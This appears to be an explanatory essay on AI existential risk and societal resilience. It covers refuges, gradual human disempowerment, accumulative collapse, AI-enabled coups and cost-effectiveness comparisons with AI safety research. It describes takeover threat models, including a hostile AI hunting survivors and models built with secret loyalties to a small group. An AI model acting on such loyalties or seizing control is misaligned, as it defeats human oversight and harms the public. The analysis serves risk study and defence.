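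Beckstead doubts that purpose-built refuges would add much. They matter only if a catastrophe happens, the people inside survive it, and they then help civilisation recover in a way that others could not. Many disasters would not meet all these conditions. Some would kill the people in the refuges too, and he includes runaway AI among these because a powerful hostile force could probably destroy any survivors. Others would leave so many people alive outside that nobody would need the refuges.

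Some existing shelters, submarines and isolated peoples could also help humanity survive a catastrophe. Switzerland has 300,000 communal bunkers, reportedly enough for its whole population, with food for four and a half months. The United States had 59 nuclear submarines in 2014, most with crews of over 100 who could stay underwater for more than 90 days. More than 100 largely uncontacted peoples live far from global travel routes and know how to survive without modern technology, though they might be less likely to rebuild an industrial civilisation.

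Beckstead thinks refuges would hold very little food compared with what remained in grain stores, livestock and fisheries after a disaster. A secret refuge might still help if survivors would otherwise divide the remaining food so thinly that everyone died. Refuges could also keep skilled people, tools and supplies together while other survivors struggled to organise. He considers these benefits more plausible than a refuge holding the last people on Earth, but small groups of farmers or survivalists might provide them without refuges.

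A pathogen designed to kill everyone is one of Beckstead's few possible exceptions, and RAND's team found it the hardest weapon to judge. Existing shelters would do badly against one that spread before causing symptoms, because people might carry it inside. Submarines would eventually have to return for food. Jebari's permanently occupied refuge would have people inside before the outbreak began, so it could protect them if new arrivals spent long enough in quarantine. This is the best argument for building refuges against AI-assisted terrorism, and it is stronger now than when Beckstead wrote because AI may make such pathogens easier to design.

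If the AI stayed, a refuge would mainly let people wait for it to break down. They would need to stay hidden, since the AI might search for them, and their food would have to outlast its reserves. According to Beckstead, government and private shelters generally hold no more than about a year's supply, which would be too little if the AI could run for several years on what it had captured. A refuge that grew its own food could last longer. But if robots could maintain everything the AI used, it might never break down, and people could survive in the refuge for generations without regaining control of the world.

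## Whether resilience helps when nothing is destroyed but people lose power

People could also lose control of their future without any disaster. Shops would stay open and hospitals might treat more patients than ever, while people had less and less say over how society was run. Recovery plans depend on a shock, after which officials can declare an emergency, engineers can repair the damage, and everyone can compare the result with how things were before. A slow loss of influence may never trigger such a plan. In the earlier sum, this danger was the separate term for permanent loss without a global catastrophe.

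### How people could lose influence without a disaster

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that the economy, culture and the state serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy. They think it may matter even more that these systems can't run without people.

In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to workers for over a century, and consumers account for around 70% of spending. Someone can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas work for wages, and because the customer has earned a wage too. If AI did nearly all this work more cheaply, most income would no longer go to workers, and companies would have less reason to make what people want. A company that kept people in charge might lose to competitors that didn't.

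States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that this need pushed rulers towards more responsive institutions. "Rentier states", which get most of their income from sources such as oil, can more easily ignore their citizens. A state that relied on taxes from AI companies would be in a similar position. If AI also ran its police and army, it would have fewer people who could refuse an order.

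Culture has also depended on people. Ideas that ruined the communities holding them tended to disappear with those communities. AI systems that write, recommend and respond to one another could keep such ideas spreading without those communities.

Losses in one area make the others worse, since companies that grow rich from automation can pay to influence laws and public opinion. People as a whole could lose their influence even if no AI plotted against them and every system did what its owner asked.

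In the milder of two outcomes that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people are prosperous but have a shrinking share of economic and political power. They compare this to the position of Indigenous cultures in North America, some of which produce more elaborate art than ever but are marginal within modern states. In the more extreme outcome, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities, even though the economy is booming. They quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, whose personal judgement is that there is a 50% chance people will gradually cede control of the Earth to AI in a way that leads to extinction, for example through pollution or war.

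The usual economic statistics might give no warning. In a simplified model that the paper presents, wages rise as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse shortly before it can do them all. So workers could be earning more than ever just before they lose their bargaining power.

### Why stockpiles and faster repairs don't help

Stored grain helps people who can't buy food because trade has stopped. If they can't afford food because nobody needs their work, a year's supply only postpones the problem by a year. Refuges protect people from a disaster that would otherwise kill them, but no such disaster happens in this scenario. Faster repairs restore the system that existed before a breakdown, which doesn't help when that system is what deprives people of influence.

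Some resilience measures could make people's loss of power harder to reverse. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even the worst societies of the past relied on people, and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. Collapse was terrible, but it limited how long a society could go on failing its people. An AI-run administration with spare data centres and automatic repairs might never collapse, even if it failed to meet those needs. It could also treat strikes and protests as disruptions to prevent.

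Hospitals should still have backup power, but it matters who can operate the backup. If nurses can keep a ward running with a generator and paper records, they depend less on the AI that normally manages it. If the backup is a second AI that takes over when the first fails, the ward becomes more reliable, but the nurses depend on AI as much as before.

Redistributing money has a similar weakness. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that governments should tax AI before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. Taxing early makes sense, but a government that no longer needed its citizens could later repeal the tax or keep the proceeds. Kulveit and colleagues call it "shifting the burden" when people who have lost their economic power come to depend on a state that no longer needs them.

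Norway has remained democratic despite its oil wealth, but it was a democracy long before it found oil. This suggests that countries should strengthen their courts, parliaments and elections before AI income becomes large. A tax on that income can then support people's influence but can't replace it.

### Harms that add up to a collapse

Resilience matters much more in another account of slow-moving catastrophe. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts "decisive" catastrophes, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, with "accumulative" ones. Under the accumulative hypothesis, even without a superintelligence, many smaller AI harms gradually weaken society until some event causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

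Her illustration is set in 2040, when AI assistants and connected devices are part of almost everything people do. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made it nearly impossible to agree on facts. Criminals have turned household devices into networks that attack power grids, and small laboratories use AI to design more dangerous pathogens. Governments watch their citizens constantly. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth, and the world economy has split into American-led and Chinese-led blocs.

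In this scenario, an AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity across three continents. Already unstable financial markets collapse, and riots break out. Years of disinformation make it harder to restore order because people no longer trust one another or their institutions. Faults in AI systems spread the disruption to healthcare and communications. Governments are too busy with their own crises to organise a joint response, regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

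A calculation, which isn't Kasirzadeh's, shows why resilience is central here. Suppose a society starts with 100 units of capacity to absorb shocks, loses 8 units a year to AI-related harms and restores 5. It could survive a blackout that takes 60 units to absorb at any time in the first 13 years, but not in the 14th. If it restored 7 units a year, it could survive such a blackout at any time in the first 40 years. If it also cut the yearly loss to 7 units, its capacity would stop falling.

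On this view, securing household devices or limiting disinformation reduces existential risk, even though neither problem could destroy civilisation alone. Kasirzadeh recommends that separate bodies monitor different sectors and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. Alongside this, she recommends central oversight of the most advanced AI. Monitoring would be difficult because nobody has established where the dangerous thresholds are. She calls for simulations to refine the hypothesis.

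She also considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that today's world is far more interconnected, and points to COVID-19, when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. This is a good explanation of how a collapse could become global, but it doesn't show that the collapse would be permanent. In the three-layer formula, it raises g but gives little reason to change e.

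No hostile AI would be ruling the survivors in her scenario, so Rodriguez's and Beckstead's reasons for expecting people to survive and rebuild would mostly apply. Irreversibility is the weakest step in the scenario and the one that food reserves and preserved knowledge could do most to prevent.

### Breakdown or lasting order

Kasirzadeh's scenario ends in a breakdown, while Kulveit and colleagues describe a society that keeps working but that people no longer control.

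Accumulative risk is easy to confuse with gradual disempowerment. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) has a single category for "gradual or accumulative loss of control". Like Kasirzadeh, it defines the category by a weakening of resilience that ends in a critical event. But its example is gradual disempowerment, in which AI takes people's jobs until they can't afford to live. A government that relied on the definition might strengthen its power grid, which would not help the people in the example.

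| | Accumulated harms | Gradual loss of influence |
|---|---|---|
| What fails | Power, trade, trust and government | People's say over systems that still work |
| Possible warning signs | More frequent breakdowns and slower repairs | A falling share of income from work, more major decisions made by AI |
| Effect of faster repairs | Can prevent the collapse | Little, or harder to reverse |
| Effect of food reserves | Keep survivors alive while they rebuild | Postpone hardship |

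The warning signs in the last column are based on measures from Kulveit and colleagues, who also propose tracking how complicated laws become, because people can't easily challenge rules they don't understand.

A society could suffer both physical destruction and a loss of human power to AI. A long blackout might end AI's control of an automated country and force people to govern themselves again, though it would cause terrible suffering. Or it might lead a frightened government to give AI more authority because nothing else could restore services quickly. The second outcome seems more likely if nobody remembers how to run the services without AI.

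### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that both accounts leave out the people who would fight back, and that feedback in them only makes matters worse as society slides towards catastrophe with little opposition. But disruptive technology has often provoked organised resistance. English textile workers, the Luddites, broke machines in 1811–12, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s, and American screenwriters recently went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than earlier workers were.

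Jedlička also doubts that people everywhere would lose influence in the same way. The European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and China's government controls its companies and public debate more tightly. He thinks the mere expectation of very powerful AI could provoke a reaction strong enough to redirect or stop its development. He calls this a "social singularity".

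This is a convincing objection to the view that gradual disempowerment is inevitable, but it is less reassuring if AI keeps replacing people. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, and that need would disappear. Jedlička himself notes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. Resistance therefore has its best chance early, while strikers can still stop production and governments still rely on human police.

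Differences between countries may also shrink over time. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if some countries limit AI to protect people's influence, the strongest economies may be those where people have the least influence. Jedlička accepts that a failed uprising could strengthen the people it targeted, and that people could permanently lose control even if they lived peacefully with AI.

### When a few people seize power

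A small group could also take away people's influence deliberately and quickly. In the past, coup plotters have needed many others to cooperate. If a plot needs 20 military commanders to obey, and each independently has an 80% chance of doing so, the chance that all 20 obey is about 1%. If obedient AI systems replaced 18 of them, the chance would rise to 64%. Real commanders' choices aren't independent, because they watch what the others do, but replacing commanders with obedient AI would still leave fewer people who might refuse.

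Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways one person or a small group could use AI to seize power. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI that is loyal to the leader personally. Someone at an AI company could build secret loyalties into systems that the government and army later adopt. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at making plans or designing weapons. The report proposes safeguards that include building AI systems that refuse to help with a coup, checking independently for secret loyalties, and giving more than one institution access to the strongest systems.

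Several of these measures count as resilience because they let a society survive an attempted coup and keep governing itself. If a parliament and the courts have capable AI of their own, a president can't gain a decisive advantage just by controlling the executive's systems. If the army buys from several suppliers, one corrupted model can't control all its weapons. But the systems have to be independent of each other, because copies of the same model used by three agencies could all have the same secret loyalty built in.

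Officers also need to be able to stop an illegal order by refusing it, which they can't do if a drone will carry it out instead. Governments could require human approval from separate chains of command before automated forces act inside the country, but a leader willing to break the law could ignore this rule unless it was built into the equipment.

Most recovery measures would come too late. After a successful coup, the new rulers would control the food reserves and could use them to reward supporters. Plans for keeping the government running in an emergency might help them govern. A manual shutdown like the one Gruetzemacher proposes for an escaped AI would be useless if only the new rulers' supporters could reach the switch.

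Countries have recovered from many dictatorships, but often because soldiers refused to fire or officials changed sides, and automating their jobs makes both less likely. People would still have a chance of regaining power if the group that seized it controlled only one country. Other governments could shelter the group's opponents and limit its access to chips, if they hadn't fallen too far behind in AI.

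### Keeping the ability to take decisions back

To protect people's influence, resilience has to preserve their ability to reverse the decisions they have handed over. Sienicki and Sienicki list three ways to do this: effective decision rights, alternatives to the AI system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. In a benefits office that uses AI, this could mean that an official can overrule the AI, staff have another way to pay claimants, and parliament can cancel the contract. The official's authority is of little use if nobody in the office can work out what a claimant is owed without the AI.

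Skills can disappear without anyone deciding to give them up. Suppose a power company has 1,000 engineers who can run its grid without AI, needs 300 to do so, and loses 4% of them a year to retirement. If it stops training new ones, it will have fewer than 300 after 30 years. If a tenth of those who remain also lose the skill each year because they never practise, it will have fewer than 300 after nine years. The electricity supply would not change when the company passed that point. To keep 300 capable engineers, the company would have to train about 12 a year to replace those who retire, and give all 300 regular practice.

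Few companies have a reason to pay to maintain human skills. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and individuals to stop investing in skills once they think AI will take over the work, even before it can. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) makes the related argument that companies replacing workers with AI save money at once but have fewer junior jobs, so fewer people become the experts who maintain complicated systems. It gives the example of software, where AI-written code still depends heavily on people to check and maintain it. This is evidence that the skills still matter, but not that people are losing them.

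*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of real conversations with AI assistants, looked for signs that the assistants were weakening people's judgement or control over their own choices. The researchers found assistants writing complete scripts for personal decisions that involved people's values, and users appeared to follow these scripts word for word. Some users treated the AI as an authority figure. In data from user feedback, potentially disempowering conversations became more common over time, but the researchers couldn't tell why.

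According to the study, ChatGPT alone has over 800 million weekly users, so even a rare pattern that affected one in a thousand of them would affect more than 800,000 people. But someone who sends their partner a message written by an AI may still be able to write one themselves. The study also doesn't show whether a ministry or a power company could manage without AI, which matters more for permanent disempowerment. Operators could test this by running a service without AI for a few days and recording what went wrong.

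A country whose staff have practised working without AI could still lose control in other ways. Practice makes people less dependent on AI, but it doesn't give an AI-run economy or army any more need for them. Farmers who can grow food without AI may still lose their land to a company that can pay more for it. To keep it, they would also need courts that protect them and a government that has to listen to them.

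Kulveit and colleagues regard limits on AI's role mostly as stopgaps. Requiring human oversight means losing some of the value AI could provide, and the more value is lost, the more companies and governments gain by evading the requirement. They also suggest faster democratic procedures and AI delegates that represent people's interests, but say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. A country that kept thousands of trained staff in reserve would pay for them every year while its competitors did not, so such measures would be much easier to sustain if the major economies adopted them together.

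## How much resilience is worth compared with prevention

A country that keeps spare engineers trained or stores food could instead spend the money on AI alignment or on enforcing limits on AI companies. Resilience can therefore reduce existential risk and still be a poor use of money, if prevention would reduce the risk more at the same cost.

### Dividing a budget among the layers

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use the formula p = c × g × e to derive a rule of working on whichever factor one can halve the most times. Under this rule, the best factor to work on is different for small and large budgets.

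Suppose that halving e once costs $50 million, halving c once costs $100 million and halving g once costs $200 million, and that each further halving of the same factor costs twice as much as the last. A planner with $50 million should spend it all on e. A planner with $850 million can halve e three times, c twice and g once, which cuts the chance of extinction to 1/64 of its original value. Spending the $850 million on e alone would halve e four times and cut the chance of extinction only to 1/16.

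The advice to strengthen all three layers therefore applies to large budgets. A small charity may do best to back a single measure. Even a large funder should spend nothing on the last layer if nothing could lower e, which may be the case with a hostile superintelligence.

The rule is for dividing money among the layers of defence against one risk, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues do not say how to divide it among different risks. They also recommend work on conditions that weaken many defences at once. For instance, a regional war may never threaten humanity directly, but it can stop governments from cooperating on AI.

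A more serious objection is that society uses the early layers much more often. Prevention and response help with local disasters as well as global ones, while a refuge is useful only once a global catastrophe has happened. With the earlier values (c = 0.2, g = 0.5 and e = 0.1), if a local catastrophe kills 10 million people, a global one 1 billion and extinction 8 billion, the expected toll is 171 million deaths.

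| Factor halved | Fall in extinction probability | Fall in average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| c (prevention) | 0.5 points | 85.5 million |
| g (response) | 0.5 points | 84.5 million |
| e (last layer) | 0.5 points | 35 million |

These three changes are equally good under the formula, but halving e saves fewer than half as many lives as halving either of the others. Governments have good reason to favour prevention and response, because they answer to people who also want protection from ordinary disasters. The difference in lives saved matters less to someone who thinks extinction is far worse than 8 billion deaths because it also prevents all future lives.

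### A worked comparison

The following example uses invented numbers to show how the value of resilience depends on which AI risks it reduces.

Suppose the total existential risk from AI is 10%. Of this, 7 percentage points come from takeover by misaligned AI, 2 from misuse or war, and 1 from a gradual loss of influence. A resilience programme cuts these risks by 2%, 25% and 10% respectively. A prevention programme that costs the same cuts each of them by 5%. The table also includes a more optimistic estimate, in which the resilience programme cuts the takeover risk by 20%.

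| Source of risk | Risk (points) | Saved by resilience | Saved by resilience, optimistic about takeover | Saved by prevention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | 7 | 0.14 | 1.40 | 0.35 |
| Misuse or war | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Gradual loss of influence | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Total | 10 | 0.74 | 2.00 | 0.50 |

If the two programmes cost the same, resilience reduces total risk more than prevention does, even when it barely affects the risk of takeover, because it reduces the risks from misuse and war much more. If the prevention programme cost half as much, it would reduce risk more per dollar than the resilience programme with the small effect on takeover.

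The estimate of how much resilience reduces takeover risk matters most. Cutting takeover risk by another 1% reduces total risk by 0.07 points, compared with 0.02 for misuse or war and 0.01 for gradual loss of influence. People also disagree most about this estimate. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect resilience to have almost no effect against a superintelligence, while Gruetzemacher thinks physical shutdown systems could let people regain control they would otherwise lose for good. Raising the estimated cut in takeover risk from zero to 20% increases the programme's total reduction from 0.6 to 2.0 points, while raising the estimate for misuse or war from 10% to 40% increases it only from 0.44 to 1.04.

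How the risk is divided matters nearly as much. If takeover accounted for 9 of the 10 points, misuse or war for 0.8 and gradual loss for 0.2, the original resilience programme would cut the risk by 0.4 points and prevention would still cut it by 0.5. If misuse or war accounted for 6 points and takeover for 3, the resilience programme would cut the risk by 1.66 points.

Prevention could also reduce the risk by far more than 5%. Someone who thinks an international ban would halve the risk should count that as a reduction of 5 percentage points, more than twice the optimistic estimate for resilience. This is roughly Krueger's reason for putting a ban first. But if a campaign for a ban has only a 10% chance of success, the expected reduction is 0.5 points.

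These savings also depend on blocking one pathway without shifting the danger to another. Sienicki and Sienicki caution that blocking an essential step in one pathway doesn't show that overall risk has fallen, because other pathways may remain open. For example, a terrorist who can't order dangerous DNA might turn to a cyberattack. A 25% cut in one kind of misuse would then overstate the benefit.

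### Preparing for a world without sunlight

The engineer David Denkenberger has worked with Anders Sandberg and two other researchers on more detailed comparisons between disaster preparation and AI safety research. Their studies cover disasters that AI might help cause but that could also happen without it, and don't measure the value of preparing for an AI takeover.

In *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022) consider a nuclear war whose smoke blocks much of the sunlight for years. The world stores only about half a year's food. They cite an estimate that about 90% of the people who survived the war itself would die if the sun were blocked for five years, assuming trade continued but nobody gave aid or migrated.

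Storing five to ten years' food for everyone would be very expensive, and doing it quickly would leave millions more people malnourished in the meantime. The alternative is to prepare to produce food that needs little sunlight, such as mushrooms, seaweed, sugar made from plant fibre, and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas. Simple greenhouses in the tropics could also grow some crops. Denkenberger and colleagues estimate that research, pilot projects and planning would cost tens of millions of dollars, perhaps $100 million.

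Most of these foods depend on working factories and transport. They could save many people after a nuclear war that AI helped to start, if most industry survived. They would be much less useful if an AI had disabled the power grid.

The study uses a Monte Carlo model, which gives each uncertain quantity a range of values and then repeats the calculation with thousands of random combinations. It estimates how much of humanity's long-term potential each dollar would save. Denkenberger built one version partly from a survey of researchers, and Sandberg chose the inputs for the other. The averages they used were:

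| Input | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of full-scale nuclear war | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Loss of humanity's potential if it happens | 42% | 7% |
| Share of that loss which preparation prevents | 30% | 20% |
| Years for which preparation stays useful | 20 | 75 |
| Cost | $80 million | $40 million |

Multiplying the first three rows gives the value of being prepared for nuclear war for a year, which is about 0.08% of humanity's potential in the survey version and 0.007% in Sandberg's. The survey version adds a slightly larger benefit from preparing for lesser shocks, such as a volcanic eruption or a regional war that cuts food production by 10%. Sandberg thinks such shocks would do almost no lasting damage.

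For AI safety, the model assumes that the existential risk from AI is about 5% on average, that some 500 people will be working on safety when dangerous systems arrive, and that doubling their work would avert 3% of the bad outcomes. Each new researcher costs $6 million over a career and eventually adds an average of 2.3 people to the field, including the recruit. These averages imply that paying for one more researcher averts about 0.02% of the AI risk. The model also assumes that AI safety has already received $3 billion, so the easiest gains have already been made.

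### Preparing for a world without electricity

The companion study, *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021), covers a scenario closer to some AI emergencies. A cyberattack, a solar storm, an electromagnetic pulse or a pandemic that kept engineers at home could disable the power grid. The study also mentions that people might deliberately cut off the world's electricity to stop a rogue AI, the kind of shutdown Gruetzemacher wants society to be able to survive.

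Strengthening the electrical grid against solar storms and electromagnetic pulses would cost roughly $20 billion in the United States and around $100 billion worldwide. Denkenberger and colleagues examine a much cheaper backup plan for feeding people if the grid fails, with one version costing about $30 million and the other $50 million.

About $5 million would pay for ten long-distance shortwave radio stations and 4,000 receivers, all with backup power. They would put 80% of the world's people within about 40 kilometres of a receiver, a day's journey without motor vehicles. The rest of the money would pay for tested instructions and government plans. After the grid failed, people could learn by radio how to treat water, make hand tools for farming and convert cars to be pulled by animals. Governments would already have worked out where to move people who had no food or water nearby.

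The next table compares the preparations in both studies with AI safety research. A value of 20 means that a dollar spent on preparation does 20 times as much for humanity's long-term future as a dollar spent on AI safety.

| Preparation and version | First dollars | Average dollar | Last dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foods, survey version | 400 | 20 | 6 |
| Foods, Sandberg's version | 100 | 10 | 3–4 |
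| Electricity, poll version | 5,000 | 100 | 20 |
| Electricity, Sandberg's version | 20 | 0.2 | 0.05 |

The very high values in the first column are largely due to how little had been spent on these plans. The model assumes that the value of the next dollar is inversely proportional to the total already spent, and at the time people had spent less than $1 million on the food plans and less than $100,000 on the electricity plans. Under this assumption, the value of each additional dollar would fall as funding grew.

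The results don't imply that food should get more total funding than AI safety. The University of Alaska Fairbanks' announcement of the electricity research, *New Paper on Artificial Intelligence, Solar Storms and Pandemics*, says that AI safety should receive more money overall, but that work on electricity loss is generally more cost-effective now because so few people have done any.

### How far the results rest on the researchers' own estimates

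For the foods study, Denkenberger and colleagues sent their survey to 32 researchers and received eight replies. Two came from the study's authors. Four came from people affiliated with the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), the nonprofit that ran the survey and works on these foods. Denkenberger and colleagues acknowledge that this could exaggerate the estimates of both the damage from nuclear war and the benefit of preparing.

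For the electricity study, the researchers polled the audience at a 2018 conference on effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. Audience members chose from broad ranges to estimate how much of humanity's potential a worldwide loss of industry would destroy. Half chose 10% to 100%, and the researchers recorded each of these answers as 30%.

Sandberg's versions provide a check on the survey and the poll, but they rest on one co-author's judgement. They also show how much two informed people can disagree. Being prepared one year sooner for the loss of electricity is worth 0.07% of humanity's potential in the poll version and 0.00017%, about 400 times less, in Sandberg's.

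The researchers nevertheless call the results for the first dollars spent robust. AI safety became the better buy only when they set several inputs to pessimistic values at once (three or five in the foods study, depending on the version, and seven or four in the electricity study). But they tested only the inputs for food and electricity. They did not test the AI inputs because they had adapted that part from an earlier, unpublished model whose creators had discussed its uncertainties. The tests therefore show that the conclusion holds despite considerable doubt about nuclear war and solar storms, but doubt about AI could still overturn it.

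Neither comparison appears to have been updated. An outside evaluation of the foods study, Bates (2023), *Evaluation 1 of "Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes"*, is more than three years old. AI has advanced a great deal since then, and two of the model's assumptions now look particularly doubtful.

Denkenberger and colleagues assume that food preparations will stay useful for 20 or 75 years, though they accept that advanced AI would cut this short, either by destroying humanity or by giving people better ways to survive. They also assume an AI risk of about 5%, which is far lower than some researchers now believe.

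A rough update shows how much these assumptions matter. Suppose advanced AI is five years away and carries a 50% existential risk, ten times the study's figure. In the survey version, food preparations would be useful for a quarter as long and AI safety would be worth ten times as much, so every ratio would fall by a factor of 40. The first dollars for food would still be ten times as cost-effective as AI safety, but the average dollar would be half as cost-effective. In Sandberg's version, even the first dollars would be slightly less cost-effective than AI safety.

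This update assumes that AI safety research remains as effective at reducing the risk. If the risk is high because alignment is extremely hard, doubling the research might avert much less than 3% of bad outcomes, and food resilience would compare more favorably again. The update also leaves out spending on both since the studies appeared.

Neither study models how the disasters affect each other. A nuclear war might delay AI for decades, and the value of rescuing a civilisation would then depend on how dangerous AI is when it returns. But a government could fund food preparation solely for the lives it could save today. Denkenberger and colleagues cite an estimate that preparing for 10% food shortfalls would save lives today for $0.20 to $400 each, while their own estimate for AI safety is $16 to $12,000 per life.

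### Current spending

If each additional dollar does less good as spending rises, the value of further funding for AI resilience depends on how much it already receives. The public figures are incomplete. The UK AI Security Institute's grants are roughly enough to pay for the radio network in the electricity study. The OpenAI Foundation's pledge is much larger, but it also covers other causes.

Adding up these amounts doesn't give society's total spending. Hospitals buy generators, banks fix software and health ministries stock vaccines without calling any of it AI resilience, and much of that work would help in an AI disaster. A funder who counts only grants with "AI resilience" in the title will think the field more neglected than it is, while one who counts every generator will think it less neglected than it is, since few generators were bought for an outage lasting months.

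Gaps in resilience funding are easier to identify than the right total. Ordinary budgets already cover measures that help in common emergencies, such as short-term backup power. They are less likely to cover manual shutdowns for power systems, food production without sunlight, or a printed record of alignment research, which have little everyday use. A new donor would probably do more good by funding one of these than by adding slightly to a large cybersecurity budget.

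### False security

Preparation could do harm if people who feel protected take more risks, a problem economists call moral hazard. During the Cold War, studies predicted that smoke from a nuclear war could starve billions of people, including in countries that took no part. Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev cited those studies as one reason he reduced his country's nuclear arsenal. A plan to feed everyone after a nuclear war might reduce the pressure to disarm.

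Denkenberger and colleagues tried to estimate how much of the benefit of food plans would be canceled by larger arsenals. The expected death toll from nuclear war rose about tenfold, from hundreds of millions to billions, while arsenals fell by about 20% before the Cold War ended. They think the reduction in arsenals cut the potential damage by around 10%, since the least important targets would have been dropped first. From this they infer that larger arsenals would cancel about 1% of the benefit. They used averages of 4% in the survey version and 0.4% in Sandberg's.

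Denkenberger and colleagues assume that having a backup plan for the loss of electricity does not, on average, change the chance of losing it. Governments might spend less on protecting the grid if they had a backup plan, but terrorists who wanted to destroy civilisation might not attack a society that could survive without electricity.

These estimates are a poor guide to AI, where a false sense of security could increase a risk much larger than the one the preparations reduce. In the worked comparison, the first resilience programme lowers risk by 0.74 points. If it made governments or companies complacent enough to raise the takeover risk by 1%, from 7 to 7.07 points, it would lose about a tenth of that benefit, and an 11% rise would cancel all of it.

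A food reserve seems unlikely to have this effect, since AI companies race for profit and prestige and probably give little thought to food reserves. A broad promise that society can cope with whatever AI does is more dangerous, because politicians could use it to argue against regulation. Kapoor and Narayanan already recommend resilience instead of restrictions on who can use AI. This would be a good policy if their expectations about AI are right, but a very harmful one if a hostile superintelligence is possible and restrictions could have prevented it.

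Private shelters could also weaken prevention, because AI executives and politicians who believe that they and their families can escape a catastrophe have less reason to prevent it for everyone else. That belief would usually be wrong in a lasting takeover, but it could still influence their decisions. Public shelters are less likely to cause this problem because they don't separate the interests of powerful people from those of everyone else. Funders could insist that AI developers' emergency plans protect the public as well as their staff.

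### Fewer warnings

Resilience might also prevent the smaller disasters that would have persuaded people to act. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI will cause a terrible but survivable disaster, and a 25% chance that such a disaster would lead to rules that halve the takeover risk. Halving that risk removes 3.5 points, so these disasters would lower the risk by an average of 0.2 × 0.25 × 3.5, or about 0.18 points. If resilience prevents half of them, it loses 0.09 points of that reduction, much less than the 0.74 points it removes elsewhere.

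The loss would be far larger if disasters were likely and people learned well from them. If there were a 50% chance of a disaster and an 80% chance that it would prompt effective rules, preventing half of the disasters would lose 0.7 points, cancelling nearly all the benefit. But if Yudkowsky and Soares are right to doubt that people would learn from such disasters, resilience would prevent few useful warnings.

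Allowing a mass killing because it might change public opinion would be indefensible. People can also learn from attacks that fail. OpenAI paused some of its training after the Hugging Face attack, although no deaths have been reported. An attack stopped by good defences could have a similar effect, provided the public hears about it.

Society can learn from companies' near misses only if companies report them. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that blaming people for creating catastrophic risks should deter them, but also gives them a reason to hide what they have done. Governments could punish concealment more severely than the original mistake and give some protection to companies that report promptly. A defence programme that publishes the attacks it stops might then provide more warnings than an unprepared society would get, with far fewer deaths.

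### Whether resilience lets AI grow more dangerous

A more sweeping argument is that safety measures make the eventual disaster worse. In *AI Safety* (2024), Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk can't prevent the fall, but it will help her climb higher first, so she could die instead of breaking bones.

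The three philosophers apply the same reasoning to AI in four premises:

1. An AI safety failure will certainly happen. They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected result.
3. Safety measures make AI more powerful, on average, by the time it first fails.
4. People shouldn't do things that they expect to make matters worse.

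It follows that people shouldn't adopt the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle they find hard to solve, and invite others to say which premise is wrong.

The argument fits some resilience measures better than others. Like a mattress at the bottom of the cliff, food reserves and backup generators soften the landing without helping the climber up, so the third premise doesn't apply to them directly. Cappelen and colleagues say they don't object to ordinary mitigation, such as developing antivirals for someone an AI is about to infect, unless it encourages faster AI development.

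They are much less hopeful about mitigating a final AI catastrophe. Emergency measures depend on fallible people and equipment, and undoing damage takes far more precision than causing it. They compare the damage to a ripple in a pond, which anyone can make with a rock but hardly anyone could smooth out. Even if defences kept pace with AI on average, a brief lapse could be disastrous once AI was very powerful.

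These are good reasons to expect terrible losses, but survivors could recover without undoing all the damage. The argument about brief lapses is stronger, because a single lapse could let an AI take control for good.

Software fixes and DNA screening fit the argument better than mattresses do, since they can stop AI from causing its first major disaster while it is still fairly weak. Suppose an unprepared society would suffer a disaster that kills 1 million people in 2028. Defences prevent that disaster, but another in 2032 could kill 5 million. If the later disaster is certain, the defences have made things worse. If they also give society an 80% chance of avoiding it, the expected toll is 1 million, the same as without defences. The defences are worthwhile if that chance is higher than 80%.

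The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the first premise. Cappelen and colleagues expect safety to fail eventually because they think it can't be perfect. But society can avoid an existential catastrophe without preventing every accident that kills 10,000 people, and delay can give researchers time to improve alignment. In the example, defences could also save many of the people who would have died in 2032.

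Looking only at the first failure can also be misleading, as one of their own examples shows. A terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and the authorities can save only the village. If they do, the first successful attack kills 30,000 people instead of 2,000, but saving the village is obviously right because the town and city would be destroyed either way.

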